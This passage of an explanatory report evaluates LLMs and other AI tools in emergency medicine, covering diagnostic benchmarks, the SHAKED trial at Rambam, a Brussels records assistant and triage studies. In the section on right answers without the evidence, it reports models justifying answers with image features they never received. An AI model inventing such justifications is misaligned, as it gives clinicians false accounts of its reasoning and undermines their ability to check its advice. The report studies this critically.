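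Medical educators have a test for such situations, and *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes how to write it. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or action, and a new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts who answer the same question. Usually, each answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

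Suppose the case is the man with pain in his side, the possible diagnosis is a kidney stone, and the new fact is that he is lying very still. An invented panel of ten might answer like this:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 3 | 0.50 |
| −1, less likely | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0, no change | 1 | 0.17 |
| +1 or +2, more likely | 0 | 0 |

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave LLMs 750 of these questions and compared their answers with those of medical students, residents and senior doctors. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reported their first results. GPT-4o did best with 63.6%, while o1-preview scored 58.5%, although it usually beat GPT-4o on other medical tests. The full study, published in 2025, covered ten models. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher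 finds*, the best scored 67.8%, and the models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students but worse than senior residents.

When experts disagree, even an expert can't expect to score 100%, so a score of 67.8% does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported average scores of 52 for students, 71 for residents and 77 for specialists. The LLMs took a different test, so their scores can't be compared directly with these, but the results suggest that much of the drop from the models' exam scores comes from the scoring method. The comparison with residents who answered the same questions as the LLMs is more informative.

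The models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. They may have learned this from exam questions, where nearly every detail is there for a reason. Emergency charts are full of details that don't matter, and a model that reacts to all of them could prompt many unnecessary tests.

Mehandru and colleagues brought the method closer to emergency work by having emergency physicians turn 194 real cases into sequences in which evidence arrives step by step and the model re-ranks several possible diagnoses each time. Two physicians who scored the evidence independently gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while GPT-5.2's had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' agreed ranking. The version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length before answering did no better.

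When this reasoning version also received a physician's explanation of each new piece of evidence, the share of cases where it ranked the right diagnosis first rose from 70% to 86%. The researchers think this improvement may reflect a weakness in how models revise their diagnoses as evidence arrives, rather than a lack of knowledge. That is plausible, but some explanations nearly revealed the answer. In one, the physician said a finding made a blood clot in the lung the least likely diagnosis.

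Both tests also reward agreement with doctors, so a model that weighed the evidence better than the doctors would lose marks. This mattered little when models were clearly worse than doctors, but matters more now that a model has beaten them at naming the final diagnosis. One solution would be to score the model's probabilities against what eventually happened to many similar patients, which would test calibration without requiring experts to agree.

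### Choosing what to find out

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs could gather evidence for themselves. It used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had one of four common conditions, such as appendicitis. The model started with only the patient's account of the illness and had to request an examination, blood tests and scans until it gave a diagnosis.

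Privacy rules limited the team to models it could run itself, all based on Meta's Llama 2. The three main models had an average diagnostic accuracy of 59% to 68% when given all the information at the start, and 46% to 55% when they had to request it. Four doctors given all the information for a subset of 80 patients averaged 89%.

The models also often couldn't tell whether a blood result was high or low, even when given the normal range, and they tended to do better with one type of test result than with all of them. Changing the order of the examination, blood test and scan results changed one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Results come back in varying order in an emergency department, so a model's advice would depend partly on which ones happened to arrive first.

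Newer systems have fixed much of this. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, which lets an LLM request evidence, look up guidelines and reuse lessons from earlier cases. On the same 80 patients, DxEvolve reached 90.4% accuracy while choosing its own tests. The doctors, who had all the information from the start, scored slightly lower, by about one patient. DxEvolve had also learned from other patients in the same collection, with the same four conditions. Still, the Llama 2 models had scored at least 16 percentage points below the doctors on these patients. DxEvolve's overall accuracy was also similar at a Chinese hospital.

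Sensitivity to order may be more persistent. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) reports that order still influenced LLMs diagnosing appendicitis in children. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes a related weakness in tests on hospital records.

These simulations also leave out the time and risk involved in ordering tests. A scan arrives as quickly as a blood pressure reading, and no other patient needs the scanner. The record contains only the tests that real doctors ordered, so Hager's team had to refuse requests for anything else, even if the model had thought of a better test. A benchmark could at least count the minutes and risk that each test adds. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) takes a step in this direction by checking the model's decisions along the way for potential harm, as well as its final diagnosis.

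### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also get the right answer without using the evidence it was supposed to need. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stress-tested six leading models on multiple-choice questions that combine a short case with a medical image. The table shows GPT-5's results. The first two rows use questions from two medical journals, and most of the others use 175 questions that doctors agreed no one could properly answer without the image.

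| Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (*New England Journal of Medicine*) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image (*JAMA*) | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image from questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, without the image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options, with the image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all wrong options with unrelated ones, without the image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
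| Replace all wrong options with unrelated ones, with the image | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap the image so that another option becomes correct (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Guessing would give 20%, so GPT-5's score of 37.7% without the image is suspicious for questions that require it. Unrelated options should make a question easier, and they did when GPT-5 had the image. Without the image, its accuracy fell to chance, which suggests that it had been relying on the familiar combination of question and options. Many of these questions are online, so GPT-5 may have seen some in training.

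The results with swapped images are more worrying, because a doctor who sees a different scan should give a different answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 33 points when the images were swapped, though Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Shuffling the options is weaker evidence, since it changed GPT-5's score by only about ten questions and did not lower it when the image was included. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and found that the order of the options mainly affected smaller models, along with Grok 4.

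In a sixth test, Gu and colleagues examined the models' explanations. Some models answered correctly and then justified the answer with features of an image they had never received. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image, which would have been the right response in an emergency department, but it received the lowest score, 3.4%.

These tests cast more doubt on exam scores than on the Boston result, because in Boston o1 had no options to choose from and almost certainly hadn't seen the records. But researchers could run similar tests on the charts without needing new patients. They could delete the presumptive diagnosis and the doctors' reasoning, or change one crucial finding, and see whether the model's list of diagnoses changed as it should.

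### What a stronger model would change

Stronger models have already improved at requesting tests and combining the results, and they will probably become less sensitive to the order of information. It is less clear that they will get better at judging how much a new fact matters. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 with this, and ICT&Health's *Study* reports that some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident. Developers may need to train models specifically to weigh new facts.

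Reasoning cannot recover a finding that nobody recorded, but a good model could prompt staff to look for it. With the aneurysm patient, it might have the nurse check whether he is lying still. This could be very valuable, but it would interrupt the nurse, who might not have time to look. Cameras and microphones could supply some of the missing information, though Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that models have been weaker with images and sound than with text.

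A model also can't weigh the needs of other patients without information about them. Mehandru and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out bed availability, staffing and local rules, all of which can affect where a patient goes. A benchmark could include these, but somebody would have to decide how much delay for one patient is worth a given reduction in risk for another. Doctors already make that judgement, mostly without putting numbers on it.

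Some of the uncertainty comes from the study's small size. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, notes that nobody knows whether o1's errors were concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients, too few to divide into such groups. Finding out would take hundreds or thousands more patients. o1 also worked from patients' records, so its suggestions had no effect on how doctors treated them.

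## A language model assistant in a working emergency department

Emergency doctors at Rambam, a large hospital in Haifa, Israel, can read suggestions from an AI system called SHAKED while they are still treating the patient. SHAKED combines several LLMs, and *Nature Medicine* published an evaluation of it in 2026. According to Yesil's summary of the results, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026), expert reviewers approved of nearly everything SHAKED produced, but doctors used it less and less.

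### What SHAKED does

SHAKED analyses the patient's record and suggests diagnoses and treatments, from arrival until the decision to admit or discharge the patient. A news report by Hadar (2026), *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות* ("From an apparent stroke to suspected abuse"), adds that SHAKED compares patients with similar past cases, interprets laboratory results and helps decide which patients to scan first. It also sends pop-up warnings about patients who may soon deteriorate, including some whose measurements looked reasonable at triage.

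Shahar Shelly, the head of neurology at Rambam, developed the system. One of his examples is a young woman who seemed to be having a stroke but had a gum infection. Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) mentions two others, suspected child abuse and a life-threatening lack of potassium. A second opinion could matter a great deal to patients like these, but a few successes can't show how often SHAKED finds such cases or how often it raises a false alarm.

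### The four-week trial

The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of the emergency department for four weeks. Doctors in one unit had SHAKED, and those in the other worked as usual. Yesil describes it as a first-stage trial under DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early, small-scale evaluations. The registry record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, lists the study as observational, so any difference between the units could also come from differences in their patients or staff. The trial's main outcome was length of stay, which measures speed more than safety.

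| Measure | Result, according to Yesil |
|---|---|
| Outputs that expert reviewers judged appropriate | 99 of 100 sampled |
| Adverse events detected | None |
| Length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units (P = 0.99) |
| Consultation time | 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED (P = 0.077) |
| Use by doctors | Fell from 68% to 30% over the study |
| Odds of use, for each further hour on shift | 28% lower (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) |
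| Odds of use for radiology consultations | 2.98 times as high (1.58 to 5.63) |

The developers have claimed larger time savings than these. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports their claim that SHAKED cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist consultation by 25 minutes. The trial's P value for consultations implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer, so the claimed 25-minute reduction falls outside it.

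The claimed one-hour reduction is also hard to see in the lengths of stay. If 30% of patients were admitted and each left an hour sooner, the mean stay would fall by 18 minutes, but the two means both round to 4.9 hours, so they differ by at most 6 minutes. Both sets of figures could be right, because the claims cover six months and include children while the registry limits the trial to adults, but the trial at least had a comparison group.

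Even with 99 of 100 outputs rated appropriate, the true share of inappropriate outputs could be as high as about 5%. An appropriate suggestion may also add nothing to what the doctor already planned. The team could have built a better benchmark by asking reviewers whether each output would have changed the doctor's plan, and could have run it on old records before the trial.

By the end of the study, a more accurate model would hardly have helped. If the usage percentages are shares of patients for whom a doctor used SHAKED, doctors received an appropriate output for about 67 of every 100 patients at first and about 30 at the end. Perfect outputs would have raised the first number to 68 and left the second at about 30.

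### How much harm is compatible with none observed

Surgeons faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when some reported new keyhole operations with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula now known as the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has had a certain complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*.

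The formula gives the highest rate of harm at which a clean record would still be plausible. If each patient has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*.

The answer for SHAKED depends on who counts as exposed. The table assumes that the two units had equal numbers of patients and that doctors used SHAKED for 49% of the patients in their unit, halfway between 68% and 30%.

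| Patients counted | Number | Highest harm rate compatible with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trial | 1,138 | 0.26%, or 1 in 379 |
| Everyone in the SHAKED unit | 569 | 0.53%, or 1 in 190 |
| Those for whom a doctor used SHAKED | 279 | 1.1%, or 1 in 93 |

A suggestion can mislead a doctor only if the doctor reads it, so the bottom row is the relevant one for harm from bad advice. A department that used SHAKED for half of its 80,000 annual visits could therefore harm about 430 patients a year, and a trial of this size would still have had a 5% chance of finding no harm. The real number may well be zero. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 exposed patients with no harm, or about 43 weeks at the trial's pace.

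This calculation assumes that the researchers would have noticed every harm. If they would have noticed only half, the upper limit doubles to 2.2%. They could easily have missed harm to patients whom doctors wrongly sent home, and it can be hard to tell whether advice contributed to a bad outcome.

The trial was equally unlikely to detect rare benefits. Suppose SHAKED rescues one in every 1,000 patients for whom doctors use it, by detecting an emergency the doctors would have missed. Among the 279 patients for whom doctors used it in the trial, there would be about a 76% chance of seeing no rescues.

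### Why doctors used it less

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but use fell both over the four weeks of the trial and within each shift. Doctors sleep between shifts, so tiredness at the end of a shift can't easily explain why they used SHAKED less in the last week than in the first.

Doctors used SHAKED much less as their shifts went on. If the decline kept the same pace, a doctor who used it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would use it for 42% after one hour, 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

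Fatigue could produce a pattern like this, though the evidence that tired clinicians decide differently is mixed. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no such effect in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service. They point out that most earlier studies analysed existing data without registering a plan in advance. A small study of intensive care doctors, *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, linked faster decision-making to more fatigue at the end of the shift, but average scores changed little over the day. Fatigue also might not reduce use, since a tired doctor might welcome help with the thinking.

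The work itself also changes over a shift. *Emergency physicians' active patient queues over the course of a shift* (Joseph, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that emergency doctors who choose when to pick up their next patient take on fewer new ones as the hours pass. Suggested diagnoses are probably most useful for new patients. Late in a shift, a doctor may mostly be waiting for results and arranging beds for people she has already diagnosed, so she may have little reason to open SHAKED even if she isn't tired.

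Reading a suggestion also takes time. Suppose it takes two minutes, and one suggestion in 20 tells the doctor something new. She spends 40 minutes reading for each useful suggestion. If one in five is useful, she spends only 10 minutes. She might accept the 40 minutes on a quiet morning but not with a dozen patients waiting, and she would need a few shifts to learn which kinds of suggestion were worth reading. This would account for a decline over weeks as well as hours.

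The odds that doctors used SHAKED were 2.98 times as high for radiology consultations as for other decisions, which fits that explanation. If they used it for 30% of other decisions, they would have used it for about 56% of radiology consultations. A doctor who consults a radiologist has to set out the patient's history and ask a clear question, and an LLM can help with both. Yesil likewise thinks doctors reserved SHAKED for complex decisions where it helped most. But if radiology consultations mostly happen early in a shift, timing could explain part of the difference, unless the analysis corrected for it.

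Doctors can make this choice well only when they know they need help. The woman with the gum infection looked like a stroke patient, and a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis has no reason to ask for another. Pop-up warnings could reach that doctor, but they bring back the false alarms and alert fatigue of the sepsis systems.

All of these explanations could be partly true, but they predict different things.

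| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Use recovers after a break and at the start of the next shift, and falls with hours worked even when the department is quiet |
| Novelty wearing off | Use in the first hour falls from shift to shift, and doctors who first get SHAKED in the third week start high |
| Interface cost | Use falls whenever the department is crowded, at any hour, and rises if suggestions appear without a click |
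| Sound judgement | The suggestions that doctors never opened would rarely have changed their plans |

Researchers could check much of this with little extra work by matching the software's logs with the staff rota and the number of patients waiting. Judgement is harder to test, because reviewers would have to read the suggestions that doctors ignored and compare them with what happened to those patients. It is also the most important to test, because it determines whether the decline was a problem. If the unopened suggestions had nothing to add, 30% may be about the right level of use, and a campaign to raise it would waste doctors' time.

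Shelly also worries about doctors using such a system too much. *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"; Shahaf, 2026) reports that he compared it to the navigation app Waze at a conference and said that years of such help clearly weaken people's own ability. He wants the system to deliberately leave a gap in the reasoning that the doctor has to fill. This might protect skills and reduce automation bias, but the system would also take more work to use. If doctors were already avoiding SHAKED because it took too long, they would probably avoid it more.

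### An assistant that hospital staff kept using

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes what looks like the opposite result at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Users open the hospital's assistant inside a patient's electronic record, and it answers questions using the patient's documents, hospital procedures and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 senior physicians used it daily and 5 gave up after trying it. The hospital then offered it to doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, and 54.6% of them used it at least once a week from the day they started.

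Finding specific information, summarising records and writing notes made up 84% of conversations with the assistant, and clinical decision support only 11%. Emergency physicians in the pilot had it summarise a patient's history before they saw the patient, a job that takes them an average of 20 minutes per patient at that hospital. The most likely reason for the difference in use seems to be that a summary can replace some of that reading, whereas a suggested diagnosis adds to it, although Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time savings or patient outcomes.

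The task may matter more than the setting. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* reports that in another hospital's emergency department, the share of discharge summaries completed rose from 92.7% to 98.0% in the year after an LLM began drafting them. But the setting in Brussels was certainly different. Staff there had 88.7% of their conversations on weekdays, compared with an expected 71% if use were even across the week. Emergency departments are open every day, so much of the use probably came from wards and clinics, where people have more control over their time.

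The contrast also comes partly from how use was counted. Even if the 561 regular users in Brussels had produced every conversation, they would have averaged only 27 each over 23 weeks. An emergency doctor who sees 60 patients a week and uses SHAKED for 30% of them would pass that total in the second week. The Brussels figures also leave out staff who never tried the assistant, and someone who first used it in the final week could count as a regular user after a single conversation. By that standard, nearly every doctor in the SHAKED unit might have counted as a regular user at the end of the trial.

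Total use in Brussels kept rising, but the increase could have come from new users while earlier ones stopped using the assistant. Other researchers can check this because Griot and colleagues published anonymised logs with a user code and time for each conversation. Researchers could learn little about safety from the logs, since staff rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies once it was in routine use. Griot and colleagues doubt that a hospital can supervise such a system through voluntary feedback.

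Rambam could easily compare the two tasks directly. The hospital could give the same emergency doctors one button for a summary of the patient's record and another for a suggested diagnosis, then count how often they press each one in the eighth hour of a shift.

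## Automated triage at the emergency department door

Doctors at Rambam could leave SHAKED unopened. Software has a better chance of being used in triage, because a nurse has to choose an urgency level for every patient anyway. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, she has three to five minutes to combine the patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history.

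### How a triage scale works

Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels.

| Level | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Patients who need life-saving treatment at once |
| 2 | Patients at high risk, who shouldn't wait |
| 3 | Stable patients likely to need several resources, such as blood tests, a scan and intravenous medicine |
| 4 | Stable patients likely to need one resource |
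| 5 | Stable patients likely to need none |

The top two triage levels depend on how much danger the patient is in, but the other three depend on how much work the patient is likely to need. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a Boston dataset in which nurses put 54.9% of patients in level 3. That level can include both a man with a kidney stone and a man whose leaking aneurysm still looks like one, and their ratings give staff no reason to see one before the other.

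Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. An under-triaged patient may get much worse in the waiting room. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, who wait longer because a stable patient has taken a bed or a doctor's time, and that harm is hard to trace back to the rating. The share of correct ratings is a poor measure of safety because it counts both errors equally, even though their harms differ. A department could almost eliminate under-triage by putting everyone in level 2, but it would then no longer be sorting patients by urgency.

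Staff also keep working on priorities after the first rating. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, based on observations and interviews in three Danish emergency departments, describes triage as a dynamic process rather than a single act of classification. A test that scores one rating per patient covers only part of that process.

### AI recommendations at three US hospitals

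In 2025, R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues published what they describe as the first study to show real effects of AI in triage. It took place in three emergency departments of one health system in the northeastern US. The software is a random forest (a model that combines the results of many decision trees), not an LLM.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes a patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems when they arrive. It then estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. If the risk of critical illness or surgery is high enough, the software recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends 3, 4 or 5.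 Nurses see the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation specific to the patient. They record whether they agree and then assign whatever level they think is right.

The researchers compared the 180 days before each hospital's launch with the 180 days after it. The launches took place between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues count 174,648 visits, while a news report, *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), gives 176,648. Only about half of those visits came after the launch.

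| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses also became better at spotting patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care. They rated about the same number of patients as highly urgent (22,769 before and 22,721 after), so they weren't just being more cautious. Patients in the high-urgency group reached critical care more than two hours sooner. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the drop in median stay to the software, a 5% reduction.

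### How much of the change came from the software

The study had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that changed at about the same time, most obviously the pandemic, could have contributed. At the first hospital, the "before" period ran from November 2020 to May 2021, when many people with minor problems were probably staying away.

The number of visits rose by 7,840 between the two periods. If all of the extra visits were for minor problems, they would have raised the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 from 23.9% to 30.4%, accounting for more than half of the observed increase. They would also have shortened the median stay, though the researchers' adjustment should have removed some of that effect. The improvement in spotting critical illness is harder to explain this way, because sensitivity depends only on the patients who were critically ill. But those patients may also have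 differed between the periods, with fewer cases of severe COVID-19, for example.

Levin and colleagues also attribute the additional visits to the software, arguing that shorter stays made room for more patients. But stays that are 5% shorter make room for only about 5% more visits, and visits rose 9.6%, excluding patients who left early, so some of the growth must have had another cause.

They also estimate that the extra visits added $12.6 million to the hospitals' operating margin if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. A hospital might therefore want the software whether or not it makes care safer. Levin works for Danaher, the group that owns the software's maker. The results may still be right, but researchers with no stake in them need to confirm them, preferably in a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems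 in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found no such trial. Taylor and colleagues didn't establish whether better triage improved patients' outcomes after they left the emergency department.

Nurses who worked with the software and often agreed with it generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than it. Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who agreed may simply have been better at triage, so the result does not show that nurses should agree more often.

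A more accurate nurse can agree with the software more often than a less accurate one, even if neither looks at the screen. Suppose the software is right for 80% of patients on a yes-or-no question, and its errors are unrelated to the nurses' errors. A nurse who is right 90% of the time would agree with it 74% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time would agree with it 56% of the time.

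Combining people and software doesn't always help. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study that compared triage nurses' predictions of whether patients would be admitted with a model's, across 46,912 visits to six Mount Sinai emergency departments. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%, and combining their predictions brought no improvement. But predicting admission is a narrower task than triage, and the study merged predictions made separately, whereas Taylor's nurses could decide in each case whether to overrule the software.

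### Why accuracy may have carried over

The software was first tested on existing records, where a 2018 study by Levin and others found that it separated patients by outcome more accurately than the ESI did. If the later improvement is real, several features of the design probably helped carry that accuracy into practice.

The recommendation arrived while the nurse was making the decision and took the same form, a number from 1 to 5. She didn't have to open another program or interrupt another task. Since every patient got a recommendation, it didn't add to the alert burden the way a sepsis warning does.

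Her rating then took effect through existing arrangements. Hospitals commonly send patients rated level 4 or 5 to a fast-track area, where staff treat them quickly and often without a bed. In Copenhagen, by contrast, dispatchers who recognised a cardiac arrest still had to talk the caller through CPR, and they often didn't do so.

The US hospitals also had more room for improvement than Copenhagen, where dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the software flagged. Nearly half of the US patients had been rated level 3, which gave staff little guidance, and patients at that level often waited a long time.

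Finally, the developers trained the software on what happened to patients rather than on the triage levels nurses had assigned. Software that matched the nurses' levels perfectly would give them no new information. The developers also fitted a separate version to each hospital. Taylor and colleagues think such tuning may work better than building a single model for all hospitals.

A benchmark based on old records could have covered the room for improvement and the choice of outcomes, but it couldn't have shown whether nurses would accept the recommendations or whether the fast-track area could handle 50% more patients.

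### The exchange rate between missed illness and false escalation

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage systems. Only four, all published between 2018 and 2021, measured things similar enough to pool. Those four tested how well AI models predicted which adults would need critical care or deteriorate, and the models' pooled AUROC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898).

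The studies' AUROCs ranged only from 0.860 to 0.894, but their heterogeneity (I²), the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain, was 94.4%. I² can be high even when results are close, because very large studies have so little random error that even small differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance. When Ashour and colleagues left out the largest study, I² fell to 47.5% and the pooled AUROC hardly moved, to 0.865. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital, and it suggests that the AUROC at a new site would probably fall between 0.80 and 0.92.

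In the same four studies, conventional triage had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.797. Some of the models' advantage comes from how AUROC treats ties. It counts a tied pair of patients as half right, and a triage scale puts about half of patients in the same level, while a model gives each patient a finely graded risk. Ashour and colleagues judged only one of the 14 prediction studies in the wider review to have a low risk of bias.

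They then estimated that, per 10,000 visits, AI triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations, in which staff treat a stable patient as an emergency. The number of extra false escalations for each missed illness avoided depends on which values in the two ranges occur together.

| False escalations added | Missed illnesses avoided | False escalations per missed illness avoided |
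|---|---|---|
| 45 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 120 | 38 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 38 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 12 | 10.0 |

The first two rows are the more natural pairings, because a more cautious threshold increases both numbers. In those rows, a department with 200 visits a day would have one or two more false escalations a day and miss one fewer critical illness every one to four days.

In a quiet department, having a doctor see three or four stable patients sooner than necessary looks well worth it to keep one critically ill patient from sitting in the waiting room.

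When every bed is full, each false escalation delays other patients. Suppose it delays three people, and 5% of those waiting are critically ill. At an exchange rate of 3.5 false escalations per missed illness avoided, the department would delay about 10 patients for each missed illness it avoided, including an average of 0.5 who were critically ill. At a rate of 10, it would delay 30, including an average of 1.5 who were critically ill. Whether that is still worthwhile depends on how long the delays are. Ten minutes may do little harm, but two hours could do more harm than the software prevents.

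Crowding also makes under-triage more dangerous, because a patient whom the nurse wrongly rates as level 4 might wait 20 minutes on a quiet morning and five hours on a bad night. A crowded department therefore shouldn't necessarily make its software less cautious. Whether crowding increases the harm from under-triage faster than the harm from over-triage will differ between departments, and a hospital would need its own waiting times to work it out.

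Ashour and colleagues calculated these estimates from the sensitivity and specificity in published studies, assuming a rate of critical illness, typically 5% to 10%, where a study didn't report one. They also assumed that no nurse would overrule the model. At the three hospitals in Taylor's study, nurses spotted more of the critically ill patients without rating more people as highly urgent, so better ranking may avoid some of this trade-off. But Ashour and colleagues rated a related study of the same software as having a serious risk of bias because, like Taylor's, it only compared results before and after the software was introduced.

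### Language models and real triage records

LLMs could read the free text that older triage software mostly ignores. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, drew on the records of 251,000 visits to test whether GPT-4 could tell which of two patients was more urgent. It chose the one with the more urgent ESI rating 89% of the time. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, reported that GPT-4 did this as well as a physician. But choosing between two patients with different ratings is fairly easy, and later studies asked models to assign the ratings themselves.

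*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on the details of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Twenty-five physicians had triaged these patients in person. The models got each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness when these were recorded.

The main measure was weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

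| Model | Same level as the physician | Weighted kappa | Average shift towards greater urgency, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 0.261 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | 0.15 |

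DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek matched the physicians far more often. Gemini's errors must have been smaller. Kappa also penalizes under-triage and over-triage equally, so a hospital couldn't use it alone to decide which model was safer.

All seven models over-triaged on average, but a model that is slightly too cautious about the typical patient can still send most of the sick ones home. When Nedos and colleagues also asked which patients needed admission, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians had admitted.

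The models performed worst where mistakes were most dangerous. Each model had to choose a destination for the patient as well as an urgency level. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best overall at choosing destinations, and scored 0.87 for eye patients on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. It scored only 0.19 for the shock room, where staff treat patients in immediate danger. An eye complaint is easy to recognise from a written symptom, while a patient in shock may stand out mainly by their pulse, their colour and how they respond. Nedos and colleagues note that the records didn't always include such signs, so the low score partly reflects missing information.

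Some outputs were also unusable, for example because the model had invented a clinic. The researchers excluded these, which removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's cases, but a working department would still have to triage those patients. If the researchers had counted the unusable outputs as failures, DeepSeek would have matched the physicians for 53.7% of patients instead of 59.4%.

This study is too narrow to show that LLMs can't do triage. Its seven models date from 2025, and all received the same single prompt, which asked for an urgency level, a clinic and an admission decision at once. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department, and the prompt appeared to matter more than the model's size or design. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18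 to 0.75, and only a prompt that led the model through triage step by step reached 0.75, close to the agreement reported between human raters. LLMs may also cope better than conventional machine learning when information is missing or the data change, as Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*.

Two other results from the German study are more worrying for daily use. Most models were overconfident, with an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 10 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested the models for consistency and found substantial variation in their answers in 23% of cases. It is much harder for a nurse to allow for advice that changes when she asks again than for a colleague who always overrates chest pain.

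Both studies also scored the models against the staff's own ratings, so a model that did better than the staff would lose marks, as in the script concordance tests. A model with a high score might save time or help a department short of experienced nurses, but the score can't show whether the model would make triage safer than it is now. Testing that requires data on what happened to the patients.

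### One stigmatising detail

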